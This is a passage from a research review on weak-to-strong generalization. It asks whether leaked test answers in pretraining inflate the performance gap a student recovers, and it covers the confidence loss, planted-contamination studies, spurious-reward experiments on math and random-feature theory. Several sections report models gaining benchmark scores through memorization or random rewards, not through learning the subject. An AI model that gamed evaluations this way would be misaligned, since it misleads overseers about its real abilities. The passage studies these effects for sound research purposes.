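Fine-tuning can bring back leaked answers that seemed to have faded. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued the pretraining of four small open models on 25 billion tokens. In one version, they put five copies each of a math test set and a programming test set into the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated models' advantage spiked and then shrank to almost nothing as pretraining went on. After fine-tuning on the benchmarks' ordinary training questions, which did not include the test items, the advantage mostly returned, and larger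 models tended to gain more from it. The experiment used correct training labels and no weak supervisor, so it supports the assumption of a high ceiling on leaked items more directly than it supports a high q.

The best evidence for a high q is how rarely large students copy their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues measured how often the student gave the same answer as its supervisor on test items the supervisor got wrong. Larger students agreed less often, even though they have more capacity to fit the labels. On chess and reward modeling, agreement across all test items also fell as students got larger.

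Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. Leakage might also explain part of the trend. If larger models remember more answers from pretraining, they will contradict the supervisor more often on those questions. The published results can't separate the two explanations because they don't report which test items each student had seen.

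### When students copy the errors anyway

The same experiments show that known answers do not guarantee a high PGR. In one variant, Burns and colleagues added the weak supervisor's label to every prompt, so the student could match the weak labels by copying them. Average PGR fell to 0.2%, compared with around 20% on the original tasks. The students had the same pretraining, including the leaked answers, but they learned to copy the label in the prompt instead.

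Another test used the SciQ science questions and held the supervisor's accuracy fixed while changing the kind of mistakes it made. The supervisor and student were both linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the internal activations of a frozen model. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, the student could easily reproduce its errors and was barely more accurate than the supervisor. When the errors were instead correct labels flipped at random, the student had no pattern to copy and became much more accurate than its labels.

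Longer training also favors copying the supervisor. When a large student learned from a much weaker supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, but finding that moment requires the correct test labels, so this isn't a usable method. Yao and colleagues saw a similar decline in a simulation, where a student first beat its supervisor and then its error slowly rose back toward the supervisor's.

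In chess, some students with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model did when simply prompted, which suggests that weak labels can hide what a model already knew. So q depends on the training method as well as on what leaked. The student may know the answer to a leaked item before training, but q falls as the student learns to predict its supervisor's labels.

### How the confidence loss protects the student's answers

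The confidence loss is designed to prevent this kind of copying. Burns and colleagues wanted the student to learn what the supervisor was trying to do without learning its mistakes, so they added a term that rewards the student for sticking to its own answers:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability that an answer is correct, and f_w(x) is the supervisor's, which serves as the weak label. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for predictions that are far from their target. f̂(x) is the student's own current prediction converted to 0 or 1. The cutoff adjusts so that half the predictions in each batch become 1, because half the answers in these datasets are correct. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts.

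This is the same as training the student on a blend of the two answers, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂(x). Suppose the supervisor gives a probability of 0.7 that "gamma decay" is the least dangerous kind, and the student gives 0.1, which the method converts to 0. Ordinary fine-tuning would pull the student toward 0.7. With α at 0.75, the value the team used for its largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0, or about 0.18.

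At that weight, the supervisor cannot override the student, because even a supervisor that gave gamma a probability of 1 would raise the target only to 0.25. The weak labels have most of their influence early in training, because the team raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of it. By the time α reaches its full value, the student has had a chance to learn which task to do, and the loss then mostly reinforces the answers the student already gives.

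With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this change to the loss function raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students agreed with their supervisors less, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. For smaller students, the changed loss function performed slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

Results with open models are more mixed. EleutherAI found that the loss helped on 16 of 21 datasets with its 8-billion-parameter student, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). That fits the original results, which showed little effect at a similar difference in model size.

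Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen-14B on labels from GPT-2, a much older and weaker model. The confidence loss raised PGR from 46% to 61% on SciQ and from 21% to 27% on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension dataset. On BoolQ, it lowered PGR from 4% to −11% with GPT-2 as the supervisor, but raised it from 18% to 33% with a better supervisor, Qwen-1.8B. The student had the same pretraining both times, so leaked knowledge alone cannot explain the difference. GPT-2 answered only 65% of BoolQ questions correctly, and its labels may have been too poor for the student to learn what the task was before the loss began reinforcing the student's own answers.

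### Understanding or memory

The confidence loss doesn't depend on how the student arrived at its answer. If the student answers that alpha decay is the least dangerous because it has learned how different kinds of radiation pass through matter, the loss protects knowledge that will also help with new questions, which is the method's purpose. If the student has memorized SciQ's answer key, the loss protects the memorized answer just as well, and the resulting PGR is misleading about questions whose answers nobody has published. In the formula, the loss can raise p, q or both, and a single PGR isn't enough to tell which.

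We can use the formula to estimate how much leakage would explain a PGR of 80%. In the invented example, if the student still recovered only 20% of the gap on unleaked items, 60% of the test would have to be leaked. In the harder version, where the ceiling model gets only 65% of unleaked items right, 27% would be enough. Because 80% was a median across 22 datasets, leakage on that scale would have to affect about half of them. That is a lot of leakage, but the known overlap rates are too uncertain to rule it out.

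Other methods also rely on the student's beliefs. Lang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether the student knows the answer to a question. When the classifier's score was high enough, they replaced the weak label with the student's own answer. This raised PGR on SciQ to 65% with the GPT-2 supervisor. One 14-billion-parameter model scored 99.6% on a SciQ item asking which disease occurs when the cell cycle is no longer regulated, paired with the answer "cancer". It scored only 13% on one asking what the little sacs at the end of the bronchioles are called, paired with the wrong answer "respiratory sacs". A high score could mean that the model understands cell biology or that it remembers the question.

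Theory also gives a reason to expect confidence to help. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, a 2025 mathematical analysis, finds that students gain more over their supervisors when the students' predictions are less spread out across the possible answers.

These methods work less well when the student's own answers are poor. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic search for better ways to train a strong student. The team built the datasets so that the student would not be able to solve them from memorized pretraining text alone. One method the agents found relied heavily on the student's predictions before training. It worked when the team moved it from judging chat responses to checking math solutions, but failed on checking code, where those predictions were much weaker. One would expect this if the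 method mainly passes along the student's existing predictions.

### Reporting PGR separately for exposed items

The most direct check is to sort the test items by whether the student saw them in pretraining and calculate PGR for each group. In the example where the student gives every leaked answer, PGR would be 57% overall, but 100% on exposed items and 20% on unexposed ones.

Goel and colleagues did a similar breakdown, but they sorted items by which models answered them correctly instead of by exposure. Across 15 of the original language tasks, students trained with the confidence loss correctly answered 71.9% of the items that the supervisor got wrong and the strong ceiling got right. They therefore corrected most of the mistakes that they had the knowledge to correct. Splitting these items by exposure as well would show whether the students did so mainly on questions they had seen before.

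Students also correctly answered 42.2% of the items that the supervisor got right and the ceiling got wrong. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that the supervisor passes on some of its own knowledge, which leaked answers in the student's pretraining would not explain.

Separating exposed from unexposed items is reliable only if the search detects most of the exposure. Suppose it finds 150 of the 300 leaked items in the example and misses the other 150 because they are paraphrases. The supposedly unexposed group then has 850 items, and its PGR is 44% instead of 20%. Since standard filters miss most paraphrases, a high PGR on items that passed such a filter is weak evidence that the student would do as well without leakage.

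Small groups of items also make PGR imprecise, because PGR divides by a gap that may be narrow. With 100 unexposed items and an accuracy near 64%, the standard error of the accuracy is about 4.8 percentage points. If the gap is 20 points, that error alone gives PGR a standard error of about 24 percentage points.

Exposed items may also differ in other ways. Questions that appear on many websites may cover better-known facts, which would make them easier for any model. It helps to report the supervisor's and ceiling's accuracy on each group along with PGR, since a supervisor that also does much better on exposed items may have seen them or may find them easier.

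### Showing the student's score before training

A second check is the zero-shot baseline, the accuracy the student reaches from a prompt alone. PGR is measured from the supervisor's accuracy, so if the student was already more accurate than its supervisor, its PGR includes knowledge it had before it saw any weak labels.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, avoid this by measuring recovery from the untrained student instead:

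Recovery = (trained student − untrained student) / (ceiling − untrained student)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) can change greatly depending on whether it is measured from the weak supervisor's accuracy or the untrained student's. In one experiment on five question-answering datasets, including SciQ and OpenBookQA, the supervisor averaged 43.1% and the untrained 13-billion-parameter student 73.8%. Training on randomly chosen weak labels raised the student to 74.7%, against a ceiling of 81.2%. PGR would be 83% by the usual formula, which measures from the supervisor, but only 12% when measured from the untrained student, because the weak labels added less than one point of accuracy. The contrast is unusually large because the supervisor had not been fine-tuned, which left it far behind the student.

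A high zero-shot score shows that the student needed little help from the weak labels, but not whether it had memorized the answers or could work them out. A low score doesn't rule out leakage, because the student may not yet understand the format or may know answers that the prompt doesn't elicit. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment, the contaminated models looked almost the same as the clean ones until fine-tuning, so the leaked answers would have been easy to miss in a zero-shot baseline. Comparing exposed and unexposed items after training could have revealed them.

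## How large is the effect of leaked answers in practice?

Leaked answers can raise a test score by about one percentage point or take it from almost zero to near-perfect, depending mostly on how many times the model was trained on them. Researchers found this range by planting test items in pretraining data and measuring accuracy. No published study appears to have varied leakage and measured PGR, so any estimate of how leakage affects weak-to-strong results is indirect.

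### Planting test answers in pretraining data

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 2 from scratch on 210 billion tokens. They spread benchmark questions with their correct answers evenly through the training text. The planted text made up about 0.05% of the data. Accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point on questions that appeared four times and by 19 points on questions that appeared 144 times.

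The model also forgot much of what it was trained on, and by the end of training, light contamination had almost no effect. The researchers trained three other models, with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and larger models gained more from the planted answers. This matters for PGR because the student is larger than the supervisor, so it probably gains more even if both were trained on the same leaked text.

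In the earlier invented test, the supervisor scored 60%, the student 64% and the ceiling 80%, for a PGR of 20%. Leakage would raise PGR to 24% if it added 1 point to both the student and the ceiling, and to 59% if it added 19 points to both.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested much heavier contamination in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The models had to write out solutions rather than choose between options. With 10 copies or fewer, they scored about as badly as models that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum.

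These copy counts don't carry over to large models, because the copies made up a larger share of the small models' training text. The MATH test set is about 1.4 million tokens, and the smallest model was trained on only about 680 million, so 100 copies made up roughly a fifth of its training text. For the largest model, they made up about 2%. The contaminated models' advantage shrank when the researchers trained them for longer on new text.

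### Gains on questions that never leaked

Schaeffer and colleagues also reworded the test problems or changed their numbers. Accuracy fell to essentially 0%, even for models trained on hundreds of copies of the originals. They conclude that the gains came purely from memorization. But their uncontaminated models also scored about 0%, so the models may have been too small to learn anything more general from the solutions.

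More capable models do seem to learn something from leaked items that helps them on the rest of a benchmark. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 and Qwen models on paraphrases of some of a benchmark's items, accuracy on the other items rose by up to 22 points. At realistic contamination rates, the gain was 10 to 11 points, about the same as with exact copies. Training on texts that only covered similar topics did not help, and most of the gain did not carry over to related benchmarks, so the models had apparently learned how to do well on that particular test.

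Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly trained a partly trained model on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a closely related but harder set, rose by 6.2 points. In *LeakScale* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on a benchmark's invented associations, which no model could have worked out for itself. The training still affected scores after they changed the wording and structure of the tasks.

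These results weaken one of the checks for leakage, which is to calculate PGR separately for exposed and unexposed items. If training on some of a benchmark's questions improves a model's answers to the others, leakage can also affect PGR on the unexposed items. The difference between the two groups would then understate the effect of leakage.

### Whether fine-tuning revives leaked answers

A strong ceiling benefits fully from leakage only if fine-tuning on correct labels preserves or brings out the leaked answers. The evidence on this conflicts. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment, fine-tuning restored most of an advantage that had faded.

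Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning on MATH's ordinary training problems improved models' predictions of the test solutions if the models had already been trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test. At 10 copies, fine-tuning made no difference, and above that it made the predictions worse. The heavily contaminated models got better at new problems during fine-tuning, but they also forgot the solutions they had memorized, and the forgetting had a bigger effect on their test predictions.

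The results may differ because Kocyigit and Yildirim added test items to the further training of existing open models, while Schaeffer and colleagues trained tiny models from scratch. Weak-to-strong students are more like the existing open models, since they are capable and any given test item is a tiny part of their pretraining data. So revival seems more likely than forgetting, though nobody has tested either with weak labels.

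### Correcting scores with planted items

A developer who deliberately adds some test items to the training data can use them to estimate how much leakage inflated the model's score on the rest of the test. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) call this spiking in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*. The developer knows which of the added items the model was trained on and how often, so they can use those items to see how memorization affects that model's answers.

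The correction uses two estimates for each test item *i*. One is d, the probability that the item was in the training data, and the other is k, the probability that an uncontaminated model would have answered it correctly. If y is 1 when the actual model was right and 0 when it was wrong, then

corrected score = average over all items of [dᵢ · kᵢ + (1 − dᵢ) · yᵢ]

If an item probably leaked (d is high), the formula gives most of the weight to k, the estimate of how a clean model would have done, and little to the model's actual answer. For example, if the model answers correctly, d is 0.9 and k is 0.6, the item counts as 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64 of a correct answer.

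Wei and colleagues tested this on Hubble, a set of models trained in pairs. They used two 8-billion-parameter models, each trained on 500 billion tokens. The only intended difference was that one model's training data also included items from five benchmarks, each repeated 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The target for the correction was the score of the model trained without those items.

Ten planted examples were enough to calibrate a simple memorization detector. The detectors tested were almost perfect on items that appeared 64 or 256 times in the training data, but barely better than chance on items the model had read once. Missing those items may not matter much for the final score, because a single reading probably changes few answers.

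Estimating k is harder and takes far more data, but it is necessary if difficult questions leak more often than easy ones. In that case, removing all the memorized items would leave an easier test, so the corrected score would still be too high.

With this method, a developer could correct the student's, supervisor's and ceiling's accuracies separately and then calculate PGR. But the planting has to happen before or during pretraining, so it is too late to use the method on the original OpenAI students.

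### Rewarding a model at random

The closest parallel to the leakage problem comes from reinforcement learning on math problems. Usually, a model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more likely. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced these rewards with worse ones, including a coin flip.

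The table gives the gains, in percentage points, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from the MATH test, and AIME is an American high-school competition.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| The answer the model gave most often in 64 tries | 27.1 | no figure |
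| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Putting the answer in the requested format | 13.8 | 10.3 |

Training a model with random rewards produced 74% of the MATH-500 gain that correct rewards did. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so a model can improve greatly on a benchmark without learning anything about the subject from its supervisor. The same method mostly failed on Llama and OLMo models, and some of them got worse.

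Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to a habit from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often works through a problem by writing Python code, even though it cannot run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. On this account, the rewards brought out a useful method rather than leaked answers.

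### Completing half-finished problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for leakage by showing models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases, and its continuation contained the correct answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, whose problems were released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed no problems exactly and got 2% of the answers right. These results are hard to explain unless Qwen had trained on many of the MATH-500 problems.

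That doesn't prove that leakage caused the gains from random rewards. To test whether it did, Wu and colleagues used a program to generate new arithmetic problems, each a long expression of fractions, squares and cubes, so no model could have seen the answers. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, it improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains, and rewards for wrong answers made the model much worse.

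The arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways, though. They require long, exact calculation rather than insight into a competition problem, so Qwen's habits may help less. Wu and colleagues also changed the correct reward to give partial credit for close answers, because few answers matched every decimal.

The two AIME exams are a better comparison because they are the same kind of test from different years. Given 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the 2024 problems exactly and none of the 2025 ones, which were written after its training data was collected. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, random and wrong rewards each raised the model's score on the 2024 exam by about 10 points. On the 2025 exam, every reward except the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Leakage would produce this pattern, but each exam has only 30 problems,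 so one problem is worth more than 3 points.

### Later replies

Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help, and some doubt that they do. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue in an online reply that several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, understated how good the models were before training. They say a trained model should at least beat the same model given a few examples in its prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format sharply lowered the Qwen base models' scores, and that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain came from adapting to the format.

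The version of *Spurious Rewards* published at the ICML conference in 2026 puts more weight on a quirk of the training algorithm, which limits how far one update can raise or lower a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its previous value. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85, whose upper limit would be 1.02. No probability can be that high, so the limit never restricts the token. A token at 0.5 can be stopped at 0.6. Random rewards push probabilities both up and down, but this asymmetry lets tokens that were already likely become even more likely. Those tokens include the answer if the model has memorized it, but they could equally be the first lines of a Python program.

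Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They calculate that the asymmetry is too small to provide a useful learning signal. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which they argue contamination alone cannot explain. By their summary, Oertell and colleagues found no consistent benefit from random rewards.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that seem to switch a model from reasoning to recall. However, the study counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. This assumes that the improvement comes from recall, which the study would need to show, since the model could also have improved by starting to use a better method.

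MATH-500 appears to have leaked into Qwen's training data, and the leaked answers probably explain some of the gain from random rewards, though nobody has established how much.

This parallel is better evidence about the confidence loss than about plain fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own solutions, so even a random reward reinforces solutions it was already likely to write. The confidence loss also trains the student on its own answers. Plain fine-tuning on coin-flip labels would push the student toward a probability of 50% for every answer, because the labels contain no information about which answers are correct.

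### Prompting the largest models

Burns and colleagues found that, for their largest student models, prompting with five weakly labeled examples worked at least as well as plain fine-tuning on thousands of weak labels. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss was still generally better than prompting.

Five examples, some of them wrongly labeled, can't teach a model much science, so the largest models must have known most of the material already. But a good prompt could bring out either memorized answers or a real understanding of the subject. Published overlap rates don't help much in telling the two apart. The comparison covers seven datasets, including SciQ and three of the ethics sets, and only Social IQa has a published rate.

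The planting experiments give mixed evidence on the OpenAI team's untested conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning. The results suggest that which method benefits more depends on how well the model has memorized the answers. Kocyigit and Yildirim's models needed fine-tuning to recall the answers, contrary to the conjecture. Schaeffer and colleagues' results with heavily contaminated models fit the conjecture better, since fine-tuning made the models worse at predicting the solutions they had memorized.

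If prompting does benefit more, the difference between prompting and fine-tuning should be larger on exposed items than on unexposed ones. This would be fairly easy to test on a model with public training data.

### Chess students that lost ground

In chess, some student models did worse after training on a much weaker supervisor's moves than they did with only a prompt, even though their pretraining data included many games by good players.

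A student can beat its supervisor and still lose ground this way. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, the prompted student 45% and the ceiling 60%. If training on weak labels brings the student down to 30%, PGR is 25%, even though the student is worse than before. (These numbers are invented.)

Burns and colleagues also passed the labels up through two models of intermediate size, each trained by the one below it, before training the largest model. This raised PGR, especially for larger students, without changing any model's pretraining, so the student's pretraining data was not the obstacle. Documented exposure to skilled play therefore does not guarantee a high PGR, which also depends heavily on the quality of the labels and how the student trains on them.

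In another chess experiment, the team fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy puzzles only. Average accuracy rose above the prompted baseline, but accuracy on puzzles rated 2000 or higher did not. Prompting had apparently already elicited most of what the models could do on the hard puzzles.

### Extra training on chatbot dialogues

Burns and colleagues raised reward-modeling PGR by 10 to 20 points with extra training on chatbot responses. The student saw both the preferred and the rejected responses without labels showing which was which, so the gain cannot have come from simply copying the correct answers.

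If people or stronger models wrote some of the responses, the student may still have learned what a competent answer looks like. The team's own explanation is that the extra training made the task more salient, meaning the model represented the relevant differences between responses more clearly. They compare this to an earlier finding that a model trained to predict online reviews learns to represent whether a review is positive.

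The extra training also raised the strong ceiling, but the team used this higher ceiling to calculate PGR. PGR also rose when the supervisors got the same extra training as the students. These results answer some of the obvious objections, but they don't show whether the gain comes from salience or leakage. The team suggests repeating the experiment with responses written only by weaker models. If PGR still rose, exposure to better answers could not explain the gain.

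PGR on reward modeling reached about 30% to 40% when the researchers combined the extra training with stopping at the best moment, which they needed the correct labels to identify. This is comparable to the results on language tasks and chess, so low PGR was not inherent to reward modeling.

### How different the student and supervisor are

Goel and colleagues provide the best evidence that students gain from knowing different things than their supervisors. They measured similarity as agreement beyond chance, a standard idea in statistics:

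similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. The researchers used each model's probabilities for every option rather than only its final choice, so two models that lean slightly toward the same answer count as less similar than two that are sure of it.

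Similarity correlates with gain at −0.85, so it accounts for about 72% (0.85 squared) of the variation in how much students gained. After controlling for the accuracy gap, the correlation falls to −0.35, and similarity accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation. Most of the original relationship may therefore reflect that students improve more when their supervisors are further ahead of them.

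The students averaged 75.1% accuracy before weak-to-strong training. Their supervisors averaged 79.2%, because the small models had already been fine-tuned on the task. After training on weak labels with the confidence loss, the students averaged 82.5%, against a ceiling of 86.3%. These averages give a PGR of about 46%.

These students started out less accurate than their supervisors, so they could not have produced this result by keeping their original answers. Training on the weak labels added 7.4 points, whereas the student in Uzunoğlu and colleagues' experiment, which was already far ahead of its supervisor, gained less than one point. Leaked answers could still have contributed to the 7.4 points if the students needed training before they could use them.

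Students correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling got wrong, but the supervisor's teaching probably accounts for only part of that success. These are yes/no questions, and two training runs of the same model will often disagree on borderline ones, so a student could get some right without learning anything from its supervisor. Training a second ceiling model and checking how often it corrects the first would show how much of the 42.2% is chance.

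Similarity between a student and its supervisor is related to leakage but cannot be used to detect it. A student will look different from its supervisor and gain more if it memorized answers the supervisor never saw, but also if it understands the subject better. Goel and colleagues also stress that the correlation they found does not establish a cause.

### Why reward modeling might recover less

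PGR was higher on public language datasets than on OpenAI's private preference data, but the setups differed in too many other ways to conclude that leakage caused the difference.

| | Language tasks | Chess | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 22 public datasets | Public puzzles | Private mixture of datasets |
| Known exposure | Likely, mostly unmeasured | Games by good players | Unknown |
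| What the student produces | A yes/no judgment | A move | A score for each response |
| Passes over the weak labels | Up to 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Early stopping | Yes, using weak labels | No | No |

Early stopping can account for a small part of the difference. On the language tasks, PGR was about 5 points higher when training stopped at the peak of agreement with held-out weak labels than when it ran to the end. The reward-modeling students did not get this benefit.

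Part of the headline contrast between reward modeling and the other tasks might also come from student size. Burns and colleagues illustrate their language and chess results with a GPT-4 student, but their reward-modeling result with a smaller student at about the level of GPT-3.5. On the language tasks, PGR rose with student size. Human raters also disagree with each other, which makes the "correct" preference labels less reliable.

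Chess fits the leakage explanation least well. Its exposure is the best documented of the three, yet PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and fell as students grew. BoolQ doesn't fit well either. Meta flagged 96% of its items as contaminated for Llama 3, but plain fine-tuning in Lang and colleagues' experiments recovered only 4% of the gap when GPT-2 supervised a Qwen model. The comparison is loose because the two figures involve different models and most of the BoolQ matches are probably passages without answers.

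It would be fairer to check whether PGR was higher on the language datasets with more leakage, since all 22 had nearly the same setup. Outsiders can't do this with the original results because OpenAI replaced the dataset names in its charts with randomly ordered numbers. Later experiments name their datasets, but the available overlap rates cover less than half of the 22 and follow different standards.

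### The experiment nobody has published

Yao and colleagues came closest to a direct test by studying saved copies of models, but their work cannot separate leaked knowledge from general ability. They found that weak-to-strong performance improved as the models came to represent high-level concepts more simply, as directions in their internal activations. This suggests that general learning matters, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from leaked answers.

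A direct test needs two students that differ only in whether their pretraining data included the answers, and the Hubble pairs already meet this requirement. The contaminated model's data included test items from HellaSwag and PIQA, two of the 22 datasets in the original experiments, each repeated a known number of times. Researchers could fine-tune both models on labels from the same small supervisor, train a ceiling for each, and compare PGR at every level of repetition from 0 to 256.

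Such an experiment would take far less compute than training new models, since only the fine-tuning would remain. It would measure the effect of exact copies in an 8-billion-parameter student, but not the effect of textbooks, forum answers and other ordinary human writing, because both models in a pair were trained on the same amount of that.

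## Do strong students beat weak supervisors when no answers were leaked?

Strong students can beat weak supervisors without leaked answers. Image models pretrained without labels have done it, and theorists have proved that it can happen in simple networks with no pretraining. The evidence for language models is thinner because people have already written about almost every task they know how to grade, which makes leakage hard to rule out.

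### Image models pretrained without labels

Burns and colleagues ran their image experiment on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people sorted into 1,000 categories, such as breeds of dog and types of vehicle. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that was trained on ImageNet's labels. The strong students came from DINO, a family of image models from 2021 that learn from pictures alone, without category names. In pretraining, a DINO model sees different crops of the same photo and learns to produce similar outputs for them.

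AlexNet labeled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. A linear probe on each of two frozen DINO models was then trained on 40,000 of those labels and tested against the correct labels for the other 10,000 images.

| DINO model | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

ViT-B/8, the stronger student, beat its supervisor, AlexNet, by 7.6 points, and ResNet-50 beat AlexNet by 4.1. ViT-B/8's PGR is lower only because it had a wider gap to close. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of each accuracy is about half a point, so both students clearly beat their supervisor.

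A DINO model learned every category name from AlexNet and still became more accurate than AlexNet. Before training, it had no names for the categories, so it could only guess and would be right about 0.1% of the time. Its result therefore can't be explained by the student already being more accurate than its supervisor before training, as some language-model students were.

It probably did so by averaging out some of AlexNet's mistakes. There were about 40 training images per category. Suppose AlexNet labels 23 of 40 beagle photos correctly and labels the other 17 as various other breeds. If DINO's internal activations for the 40 photos are similar, a simple linear probe can't easily give 17 of them different labels, so it labels nearly all of them as beagles. But if AlexNet had labeled most of the beagles as basset hounds, the probe would have learned that mistake.

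This matches the earlier SciQ experiment, in which students overcame random errors but not predictable ones. In another language test, Burns and colleagues mislabeled the longest questions, and students quickly learned to repeat the errors. They warn that random errors are a poor substitute for the errors people make.

### What the unlabeled images gave away

Burns and colleagues say this experiment avoids pretraining leakage because DINO saw no classification labels. The answers did not leak, but the images still reflected some human judgment.

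The standard DINO models learned from ImageNet's training images without the labels. ImageNet's creators collected those images by searching the web for each category and asking people to check the results. The photos therefore tend to show one recognizable object, and they include more than 100 breeds of dog, far more than a random sample of photos would. A model that learns to tell such photos apart will tend to learn the distinctions between ImageNet's categories, because people chose the photos to illustrate them. People also invented the categories themselves, as they did for most benchmarks.

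This is a much weaker kind of help than a leaked answer. DINO's pretraining included no examples of classification and nothing to indicate that two different photos belonged to the same category.

A cleaner test would use a model pretrained on uncurated images, such as random frames from video. That model would probably be less accurate on ImageNet whether it was trained on weak labels or ground truth, so PGR could rise or fall.

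The experiment also can't show how much leakage contributed to the language results. The image students' PGRs of 42% and 58% are close to those of the largest language students after plain fine-tuning, but the tasks are so different that this may be a coincidence.

### Students with no pretraining at all

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied models with no pretraining in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*. Their teacher and student are both two-layer networks. The first layer converts each input into random features and never changes. The second layer takes a weighted sum of those features, and only its weights are trained. The student is stronger because it has many more random features.

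The teacher trains on correct answers until it is as accurate as its few features allow. The student starts with all its weights at zero and trains only on the teacher's answers.

The student can still beat its teacher because gradient descent, the standard training method, learns patterns that vary strongly across the student's features faster than it learns faint ones. The teacher has too few features to represent the correct function exactly, and much of its error falls in the faint patterns. If training stops early, the student learns the strong patterns without copying most of the teacher's errors.

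After training for time t, the share of a pattern that the student has copied is

share copied = 1 − e^(−λt)

where λ is the strength of the pattern. Suppose the correct function has a strength of 1 and the teacher's errors have a strength of 0.01. At t = 5, the student has copied 99% of the correct function but only 5% of the errors. By t = 1,000, it has copied almost all of both, and it is no better than its teacher.

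The gain can be large. Medvedev and colleagues measure average squared error on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. In networks whose features are linear, the student's error can be roughly the square of the teacher's. Ignoring constant factors, a teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of 0.01. For a common type of nonlinear network, the exponent is at least 1.49 instead of 2, if an assumption about random features holds, as it has in many tests. In the team's simulations, the exponent was about 1.85. In both kinds of network, PGR approaches 100% as the teacher gets larger.

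### Why a very weak teacher isn't enough

Medvedev and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the student can improve. If the teacher's error is T, then

student's error ≥ (√(1 + 3T) − √(1 − T))² / 4

| Teacher's error | Lowest possible student error |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 |

A teacher that has learned almost nothing can therefore produce only a poor student. Adding more students in between, each trained by the one before, doesn't remove this limit. If the first teacher has an error of 0.9, no such chain can produce a student with an error below about 0.47.

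The limit applies only to networks of this kind, and nobody knows whether language models have a similar one. They might not, because a random-feature student starts with no knowledge of the task, while a pretrained model may already be good at it. If a language model does very well after training on nearly useless labels, most of its knowledge must have come from pretraining.

The proof also assumes that the correct function lies entirely in the patterns the student learns fastest. That is a strong assumption for a network that has learned nothing about the world. For example, we have no reason to expect that the patterns a random network learns fastest would pick out "alpha" as the answer to the SciQ question about the least dangerous radioactive decay. So the result shows that weak-to-strong generalization doesn't logically require leakage, but we can't infer much from it about how a language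 model answers science questions.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for convolutional networks, which are often used for images. Its linear teacher always makes some mistakes. With enough data, its nonlinear student reaches a test error near zero while still disagreeing with some of the teacher's labels. If the student trains until it matches every label, its error rises almost to the teacher's.

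### Why language models may still need pretraining

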